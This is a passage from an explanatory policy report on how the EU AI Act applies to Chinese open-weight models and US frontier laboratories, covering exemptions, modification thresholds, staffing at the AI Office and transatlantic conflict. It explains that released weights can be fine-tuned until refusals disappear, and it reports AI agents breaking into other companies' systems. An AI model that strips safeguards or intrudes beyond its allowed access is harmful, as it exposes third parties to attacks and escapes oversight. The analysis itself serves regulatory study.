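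Chinese developers' presence in Europe varies. Alibaba sells cloud computing and runs online shops there, ByteDance owns TikTok, and Huawei sells telecoms equipment, so all three have property and income that the EU could reach. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are younger companies built around their models, and none appears to have announced an EU office. Ireland's data-protection authority has supervised DeepSeek's AI, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, but that does not prove DeepSeek has an Irish office. A company with a main office in one member state normally deals with that state's data-protection authority, whereas the Italian and German authorities each acted against DeepSeek separately.

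When the enlarged AI Office began work in July, AP named DeepSeek among the companies the office would monitor. In October Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that several Chinese firms had received binding requests for information, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She did not name the firms or say whether the questions concerned safety or copyright.

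It is unclear whether the Chinese firms replied. In November, Virkkunen said that companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the requests had gone to "the largest companies" and did not mention China. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that if a developer does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

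### The open-source exemptions

Some Chinese developers may have far fewer obligations to the AI Office than OpenAI does, because Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from three duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
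| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Safety duties in Article 55 | Do not apply | Apply |

According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), lawmakers made the exemptions because open models help research and the economy, and because publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to secure. The copyright duties remain because published weights reveal little about the training data.

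To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. Most Chinese models are open-weight rather than fully open-source, as ITPro explains, because their developers keep the training data and some of the code private. That does not cost them the exemption, which does not depend on publishing the data. A restrictive licence does. The European Commission's examples of disqualifying terms are:

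- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a duty to obtain an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A licence may forbid dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria, but it may not unfairly exclude people because of their country of origin. A developer whose licence excluded Europeans could therefore lose the exemption, although it would not need the exemption if the exclusion kept its model off the EU market.

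The developer must not charge for the model either, and the Commission counts indirect payment, such as making users buy support or hand over personal data. Optional paid services are allowed. DeepSeek gives the weights away but also sells access to models on its own servers. It would probably not lose the exemption for this, because nobody has to use the paid service.

None of the three exemptions applies to a model that poses systemic risk. The Commission says only that an open licence is not enough to excuse the provider of such a model. The rule makes sense, because outsiders can study a model from its published weights but can't learn from them what the developer found in its own tests, or whether it ran any. An open release is also harder to undo, which strengthens the case for checking the model first.

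The exemptions matter especially for DeepSeek's V4-Pro because it is close to the threshold for systemic risk. If the model is below the threshold and has an open-source licence, DeepSeek in practice needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Above the threshold, the company also needs a representative, full documentation and a safety assessment.

Open weights give the Commission one advantage, because it can download a model and examine it in depth without the developer's cooperation, which it would need for a closed model. Its Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, alongside American and European models, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing several too. The Centre has held no talks with the developers about special access, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські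 моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which cites Politico. The Commission describes the testing as scientific research, not enforcement. But benchmark results and tests of autonomy are among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, so the same kind of testing could support a designation. Such tests cannot show how much computation the developer used or whether it assessed the risks before release.

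### One model after release

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou uploads a model with systemic risk to Hugging Face. Within a week, a cloud company in Frankfurt is renting out access to one copy, a software company in Munich has built a hiring tool on another, and a student in Lisbon has downloaded a third at home.

A month later, researchers find that the model is very good at breaking into hospital networks. The Commission asks the laboratory to withdraw it, and the laboratory deletes the files from its page. The three copies still work, as do any that other people have uploaded under new names. The laboratory has no technical way to reach these copies and does not know who has them.

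The model's safeguards are just as hard to maintain. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but none of those protections comes with the download. Only the model's training to refuse certain requests remains, because it is part of the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. The Act requires the laboratory to manage risks throughout the model's life, but after release the laboratory can do little except learn about incidents from the news and make its next model safer.

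The people and companies with copies in Europe remain within reach of European authorities. The AI Act gives them few duties, however.

| Who has the model | Duties under the AI Act | How authorities could act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Hangzhou | All duties for models with systemic risk | Information requests, fines, a request to withdraw |
| Hugging Face | None for a model that someone else uploads | Notice of illegal content under the Digital Services Act |
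| Cloud company in Frankfurt | None for the model; disclosure if it offers its own chatbot | Mainly other laws, such as those on cybersecurity |
| Software company in Munich | Provider of a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Orders and fines from the national authority |
| Student in Lisbon | None, for private use | Criminal law, if the student uses the model for an attack |

The Frankfurt cloud company's position is unusual in EU product law. A firm that imports toys from China must check that the manufacturer has met the safety rules. The AI Act places similar duties on importers of high-risk systems, but it has no importer category for models, so the company can earn money from a Chinese model without checking whether the developer tested it.

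### When someone changes the model

Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the European Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Take an original trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3:

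3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives the computation for any further training. The token counts below are illustrative.

| Modification | Training text | Computation | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to stop refusing, with 10,000 examples | 10 million tokens | 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.0002% |
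| Adapting the model to hiring | 1 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.02% |
| Retraining on a very large new dataset | 5 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | About 100% |

Only the third modifier comes near the threshold. If it crosses that threshold, it becomes the provider of the modified model, though its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

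If the Munich company makes the second modification and sells the result as a hiring tool, it is responsible for the tool as the provider of an AI system, while DeepSeek remains the provider of the model. Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* describes a similar real example, Tenet, which the American legal-software firm Harvey built by further training Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If Harvey used less than a third of the computation used to train Kimi K3 originally and sells Tenet in Europe, Harvey would be responsible there for the legal assistant, and Moonshot AI for the model inside it.

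The first modification is the one that matters for safety. If the student in Lisbon trains DeepSeek-V3 to stop refusing requests and uploads the result, nobody has a safety duty under the model rules for the altered copy. The student is not a provider under the one-third test. DeepSeek is still a provider, but its model is below the threshold for systemic risk and nobody has designated it as a systemic-risk model, so DeepSeek has no duty to assess what happens when someone removes the safeguards. Even its lighter duties for this model can wait until August 2027, because it released the model in 2024.

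The law deals with modified models better if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission justifies its threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification that large would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Removing refusals is one of the most predictable modifications of open-weight models, so the laboratory in Hangzhou should have tested its model with refusals removed before release, and should not have published the weights if that version was too dangerous.

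The Commission could also treat the student as a provider despite the small amount of computation used. The one-third figure is only indicative, and a model that helps with attacks after years of refusing has arguably undergone a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission's plain-language General FAQ weakens that argument. It says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation, so a student who relied on it would have grounds to complain. The Act also covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, which may not include uploading a file as a hobby.

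Computation is a convenient test because a company can calculate it in advance, and the high threshold spares thousands of small firms from rules meant for large laboratories. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm commentary in Technology's Legal Edge, notes that few current modifications are expected to meet the threshold. But computation measures the effort put into a modification and is a poor guide to its effect, since removing a safeguard takes far less effort than building one.

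A further oddity appears when the modifier does not know the original computation and can't estimate it. The guidelines then replace the one-third test with a fixed number:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not

If DeepSeek had kept its figures secret, the threshold for modifying V3 would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^24, or about 150 billion tokens of new text instead of 5 trillion. A European company that modifies a model therefore becomes a provider sooner if the original developer kept its figures secret, even though the company then has less information with which to comply.

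### What happened when regulators acted against DeepSeek

Data-protection and consumer authorities have already tried to apply European law to a Chinese AI company. The table, which includes South Korea for comparison, draws on Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters, and on the sources discussed below.

| Authority | What it wanted | DeepSeek's response | Outcome |
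|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, data protection, January 2025 | Information on its use of personal data | Said that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply | The authority blocked the app |
| Berlin, data protection, May 2025 | Compliance with the rules on sending data abroad, or withdrawal of the app | Did not comply | The authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app, and both refused |
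| South Korea, data protection, February 2025 | Compliance with its privacy rules | Admitted overlooking some of the rules | Suspended new downloads; service restored in late April |
| Italy, competition and consumer protection, closed December 2025 | Warnings that the chatbot can give false answers | Offered binding commitments | Warnings in Italian |

DeepSeek made the same argument as Clearview AI in its answer to the Italian data-protection authority, which the authority made public in January 2025. That argument would be weaker under the AI Act, which covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The block seems to have been incomplete. In December the Italian competition authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to show warnings in Italian, which would have had little purpose if nobody in Italy could use the service.

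Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said DeepSeek had given her no convincing evidence that China protected German users' data as well as the EU does. In May 2025 she asked the company to meet the rules or withdraw its app voluntarily, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. A year later both had refused to remove it, according to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*. She then planned to use the complaint procedure that the Act requires platforms to offer, and then an independent dispute-settlement body, though neither step forces a quick removal.

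The consumer case went better. DeepSeek argued that no developer can fully prevent false answers, but it agreed to add a permanent warning below the box where users type and another on the registration page, and to work on making such errors rarer. It had 90 days to do this, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Before the case, its only notice was a general one that was not in Italian.

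The difference may lie in what each authority asked for. A banner is easy to add, but Kamp's demand concerned the storage of user data on computers in China, where the authorities have wide powers of access, and DeepSeek could not change Chinese law. A request from the AI Office for a training summary is closer to the request for a banner, while a demand for full access to an unreleased model would be closer to Kamp's. DeepSeek may therefore comply with some of the AI Act even if it resists the rest.

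All four cases concerned the app and the service behind it, and none affected the weights. When the Munich company runs DeepSeek's model on its own server, no user data needs to go to China, so Kamp's objection does not apply. Blocking the app would not affect that company.

### Beijing's controls

The Chinese government can act before an open-weight model is released, while it can still be stopped. In June 2026 it held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. In May, a Chinese expert panel had proposed a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would need only registration, advanced technology would need a security review, and developers would keep the most sensitive models unpublished or within China.

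On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

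The draft would not remove Chinese models already on European computers. For later models, licensing could work as a safety check if officials refused licences for models too dangerous to publish. But export controls protect the exporting country's interests, and a model that China can safely export may still endanger a hospital in Ghent. The simpler procedure for open-source releases might also give a lighter review to the models Europe can least control.

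If Beijing held back the weights of China's best models but still allowed API access, the AI Office's task would become easier in one respect, because a hosted model has a provider that can monitor it and switch it off. European companies would lose the control and low cost that drew them to open weights, and more of their data would go to China.

China's own safety rules help Europeans only indirectly. The main regulations on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service within China, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, so they do not cover the release of weights abroad. A developer that offers the same model in China must comply with them, and Europeans may benefit from that work. The benefit is limited because the rules mostly concern content shown to the Chinese public, and users abroad can remove the resulting safeguards.

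A developer could still submit its Chinese safety documents to the AI Office. Companies that have not signed the Code may prove compliance by other adequate means, and nothing prevents them from using evidence prepared for another regulator. But the EU and China have no agreement to recognise each other's tests. In October 2026 the Commission denied receiving a formal invitation to join China's new international organisation for AI cooperation, after press reports that Beijing had proposed it, according to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*.

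### Developers or European hosts

The best argument for pressing the developers is timing, because only the laboratory in Hangzhou can test its model before anyone else has it and decide not to publish it. The laboratory also has the training records, which no host or user can reconstruct. Pressing the developers is also fairer to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to answer the AI Office's questions and could reasonably object if a rival whose model is three months behind theirs ignored the same questions without consequence.

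This approach should work best with Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large businesses in Europe. It is weaker with a start-up with no assets there to seize. Such a company could stop selling API access to Europeans, leave any fine unpaid and keep uploading weights.

The argument for regulating European hosts rests partly on hardware. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

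1,600 ÷ 80 = 20 chips

A user would need 20 expensive chips just to load the model at that precision. Few people own such equipment, so most users of the largest models depend on a cloud company. That company could check its customers' identities, look for signs of attacks and refuse to run copies with their safeguards removed. The EU has used intermediaries in a related case. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the banned apps reach users through their platforms.

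Duties on hosts would also leave gaps. A criminal can rent servers outside the EU or run a small model on an ordinary laptop. Compression lets a large model run on fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality. Imposing these duties would also require amending the AI Act, which places none on a company that merely hosts someone else's model.

The burden would fall on European businesses. If firms such as Ecosia and the Munich company had to evaluate a Chinese model for loss-of-control risks before using it, most would lack the expertise and might return to American suppliers. Strict filters could also obstruct legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help analyse the attack. According to ITPro, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote afterwards that the safeguards on leading closed models can block defenders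 as well as attackers.

A sensible division of duties would leave testing with the developer and give hosts narrower duties they can perform, such as checking who their customers are and responding to warnings about a particular model. The hosts' duties should apply only to the most capable models, which need so much hardware that they are hard to run without a host. None of these duties would stop someone with a private copy of a smaller model.

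The Commission can begin without a new law or the developers' cooperation. It can test each major open-weight model as soon as it is released, designate those that qualify as models with systemic risk, and publish enough of the results for European cloud companies to decide whether to offer each model. The tests would come too late to prevent a release, but they could limit how widely Europeans use a dangerous model.

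## What limits enforcement in practice?

Testing every major open-weight model on release would take skilled people, and the AI Office has only about 40 working on AI safety. Even a larger staff could not test a closed American model if its developer or the American government refused access. The Commission also has to consider how Washington might respond to penalties on an American company.

### How many people enforce the rules

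In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other 73 mostly do work unrelated to enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation, health and "societal good".

Published staff totals differ mainly because they were reported at different times. The Commission's page still gives "more than 125 staff", the figure that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety team at 36 people, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, put it at 37. In June, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the team had more than 40, according to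 Agence Europe.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, as many as the safety team has. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said the Office was already adding them, but Soares reported that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported that the Office wanted 53 more people in November 2025. Before that, it had planned to recruit 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. It was still about 15 short of that in July 2026.

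| Group | People |
|---|---|
| AI Office, July 2026 | 145 |
| Safety and compliance teams together | 72 |
| The same two teams, if they received all 38 proposed posts | 110 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising general-purpose models, by 2030 | At least 160 |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical |

The recommendation that Christoph reports from the think tank Pour Demain covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. It should therefore be compared with the safety team and part of the compliance team, not with the Office's total of 145. Even with every proposed post, the two teams would be 50 people short. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, with about 30 working on the Act, and set a higher target of more than 200 to implement it (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*).

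The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. The safety team has 38 people, or between two and eight per provider. That may be enough to read each company's reports and question its staff, but it is very few for repeated testing, especially since the team must also watch for models below the threshold. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

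Other parts of the Commission could take on some of the work. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so a separate team already examines the risks of that service. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Why the posts are hard to fill

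Transformer reported that the AI Office's recent job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard for managers to offer more.

Recruits must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Many European specialists already work in the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

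The Commission has also been slow to fill senior posts. The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times (*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

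The Office has nevertheless hired some strong specialists, including people from Google and the UK AI Security Institute. At least two of its staff moved the other way in 2025. The British institute can pay more than normal civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

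By April 2026 the institute had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. But it is a research body and enforces no law, so its staff don't have to prepare cases that will stand up in court. Matching the institute's technical staff would give the AI Office better evidence, but the Office would still need lawyers and investigators to use it.

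### Five months of waiting for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos to 12 American technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. No EU body was known to have tested the model. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that the German agency had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice but did not say whether it had access.

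The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Its published results suggested a large advance in cyber abilities, though it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

One explanation for the difference is legal. The AI Office had no power to demand access until August, and Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. The Decoder puts more weight on Europe's lack of a technical body comparable to the British institute. That institute had no legal power over Anthropic either, which supports The Decoder's view.

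In late May, after lobbying by the EU, Anthropic offered the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA access to its Mythos model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that ENISA would join Anthropic's partner programme, whose members may use the model only for defence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the two sides then negotiated for months over the type and scope of access.

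The American government complicated the talks. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access* (2026). Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the order reserved the models for Americans. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The White House later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain.

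On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not receive. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the UK institute did not get it either. Technical skill and good relations were therefore not always enough to secure access. But the UK institute's exclusion did not last. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

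### Access by agreement and access by law

ENISA tested Mythos because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas the AI Office can order an evaluation.

| | ENISA's access | Evaluation by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with the company | Decision under Article 92 |
| Who chooses the version | The company | The Commission |
| Main purpose | Finding and repairing security flaws | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risks |
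| If the company refuses | No penalty | A fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| Models it can cover | Any the company will share | Models within the scope of the Act |

ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Voluntary access can begin before a model's release and can cover models never offered in Europe. But the developer can set conditions on that access or end it, perhaps because the results are embarrassing.

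The AI Office would have to show that Mythos is on the EU market before it could compel access to the model. This may be easier for the most recent version, Mythos 5.2, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is generally available. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 in Europe, the Commission could argue that Mythos 5.2 is a version of a model already on the market, and demand access to it even if Anthropic has approved no European customer for Mythos.

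The Office would also need people who could use that access, since a serious test of an agent takes weeks and needs specialists in both hacking and AI. A company forced to give access might give evaluators only what the decision specifies. The Office therefore has good reason to ask for cooperation first, although companies have more reason to agree now that it can fine them.

### When American law forbids what European law demands

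Suppose the Commission orders the San Francisco laboratory to let the Commission's evaluators use a model without safeguards, and the US Department of Commerce forbids the laboratory to show that version to foreigners. The laboratory could not obey both orders, and it would almost certainly obey the American one, because the US government can act directly against its headquarters and staff.

The AI Act has no specific rule for such a conflict. The Commission could argue that a company that chooses to sell in Europe must be able to meet European requirements. The laboratory could answer that a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach and that it had no lawful way to comply. That defence would be stronger if it had asked the US government for permission and been refused. A restriction on the model might then be easier to justify than a large fine, since the Commission could say that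 nobody in Europe could check whether the model was safe.

The conflict matters less if the American order also bars European customers, as the June order did. The model is then largely off the European market, and the remaining danger comes from people or agents using it elsewhere. The hardest case would be an order that let the laboratory sell to a bank in Madrid but barred it from showing European regulators the weights or the version without safeguards. Europeans would then depend on a model that only the American government could examine fully.

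One possible compromise is for European evaluators to work on the laboratory's own computers in the United States under an American licence. Christoph also mentions an international network of evaluation bodies, which includes the EU, the United States and the UK and is developing shared testing methods. These methods could let the AI Office use American test results, but the US government would have to be willing to share them, and American officials would have to have tested for the risks that worry Europeans.

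The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Get over your X* imagines a more severe conflict, in which the White House announces a law that bars American technology companies from complying with EU digital rules and lets them recover damages. The law is modelled on the EU's own blocking statute, which bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. Such a law could stop a laboratory from sending the AI Office even a risk report, whereas an export order mainly restricts the technology itself. The scenario is hypothetical, but the June order showed how quickly the American government can cut off access to a model.

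### Pressure from Washington

The American government has threatened retaliation over other EU technology laws. Soares reported that after the Commission fined Google in July 2026, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". That case concerned competition, but the Irish MEP Michael McNamara sees a risk that the American government will also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

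Trade is the most obvious means of retaliation. The EU and the United States agreed a trade truce, the Turnberry deal, in July 2025. Within weeks, Trump threatened new tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate American technology companies, according to AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025). The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later hinted that lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium would depend on looser digital rules, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Fining an American AI laboratory could therefore lead to job losses in the European steel industry.

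The American government has also used technology and travel to apply pressure. It sanctioned judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, cutting them off from American software and blocking bank transfers, according to Euractiv. It barred some EU citizens from entering the country, including a former Commission official connected with rules on online hate speech. For three months it considered restricting AI chip exports to 17 EU countries, then decided against it.

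These threats are credible because Europe relies heavily on American suppliers. Three American companies provide 70% of Europe's cloud computing, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. Even a European company running a Chinese open-weight model may use an American cloud. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* adds that the EU has promised to buy large quantities of American AI chips, partly to avoid higher tariffs and export controls. A dispute that delayed those chips could also slow the European companies that might one day replace American suppliers.

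Some evidence suggests that such concerns affect decisions in Brussels. The New York Times, drawing on more than 20 interviews, reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to increase regulation. According to Uuk, they were weighing the economic and geopolitical risks of acting if other countries did not follow. That decision was about further regulation, but the same risks could also discourage a large fine or a ban under the existing Act. The newspaper also attributed the delay to shortages of staff and money, so pressure from Washington does not explain all of it.

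The Commission's conduct so far does not suggest that the pressure has stopped enforcement. It fined Google despite the likely reaction and has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules. But the Commission has not yet penalised an American laboratory under the AI Act, which would be its hardest decision.

### What Europe can bargain with

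American technology companies have repeatedly changed their products to keep selling to the EU's roughly 450 million consumers. They may prefer to comply even when they welcome their government's support. Google changed its search results in September, two months after Trump's warning.

The United States would also lose from a trade war. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, value the trading relationship at $1.5 trillion. The European Parliament has added a condition to the Turnberry deal that lets the EU suspend it if the United States does not carry out its terms by the end of 2026. American pressure may also be self-defeating. The Atlantic Council warns that heavy use of unilateral measures encourages Europeans to rely less on American suppliers, which would then lose customers.

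Most of the leading American laboratories signed the Code of Practice a year before the Commission could fine anyone. They had commercial reasons to sign, since signatories can expect fewer demands for information and business customers like to see evidence of compliance. Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some developers were interested in using the Code as a worldwide baseline. However, signing does not guarantee cooperation. Anthropic had already signed when it launched the Mythos preview, but it is not known to have given any EU body access at launch.

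American states now impose some similar duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A laboratory that has prepared these documents for California has already done part of the work the EU AI Act requires. The state laws also make it harder to argue that such duties exist to disadvantage American companies, though an administration that opposes AI regulation in general may not be persuaded.

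Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several MEPs, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. They argued that the system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls in early February 2027.

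Experience with the Digital Services Act partly supports this view. Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. But the team behind those cases was larger and had experience from competition law. A hurried AI Act case with weak evidence could fail in court and still provoke retaliation. For a small office, an early evaluation is a better test of its powers than an early fine, because an evaluation produces evidence and puts little burden on the company if the model proves safe.

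Enforcement also depends on which cases are chosen. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in Dagens PS against spending all available resources on cyberattacks and loss of control simply because those risks make headlines. Her concern is reasonable, since the Act also covers manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but with about 40 people in the safety team, each added priority leaves fewer to investigate the others.

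The EU is also trying diplomacy. Von der Leyen has pledged that Europe will help shape the AI race, and talks on the pace of development could cover models that never reach the European market. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that MEPs were divided, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the proposal, and 20 other countries have signed it. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", so an early agreement that binds American laboratories looks unlikely. Talks could still produce common tests or a way to warn other governments about incidents, neither of which would require the US to accept the AI Act.

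### What more money could change

Staffing is the cheapest of these problems to reduce. Raising the safety team from 38 people to Pour Demain's 160 would take 122 more. If each cost €200,000 a year in salary and overheads, an illustrative figure, the total would be:

122 × €200,000 = €24.4 million a year

That is less than 0.1% of the €30 billion in public and private money that the EU hopes to attract for large AI computing centres. Money could also pay for more secure test computers and for outside firms to run evaluations, which would avoid some of the limits of the EU's pay scales. It would not by itself shorten recruitment or remove the citizenship rule. Those changes require political decisions, and without them the Office could have a larger budget and still have unfilled posts.

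A better-equipped Office would probably gain better voluntary access too, as the British institute did. But more resources would not overcome an American export order or get a laboratory to reveal a model it had decided to keep to itself.

Money can reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, but only over many years. The Commission awarded a contract for European cloud services in April 2026, and in June it proposed a law that would let it buy such services jointly for member states. Alexandre de Streel of CERRE told Euractiv that creating customers for European technology could work much better than laws focused on supply. Even if he is right, a hospital in Ghent will not replace its American software before the AI Office has to decide its first cases. In May, Parliament's main political groups called for investment in European models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament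 calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. A strong European laboratory would give customers an alternative if an American model disappeared, but it would not make the remaining foreign models easier to inspect.

Enforcement also depends on whether the Commission is willing to accept a dispute with Washington, which a larger budget would not settle. Voss, who belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, said this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission has enough staff to open the formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported in December. Washington's reaction would show how much retaliation a first case under the AI Act is likely to bring.

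## Who pays if a foreign agent causes damage in Europe?

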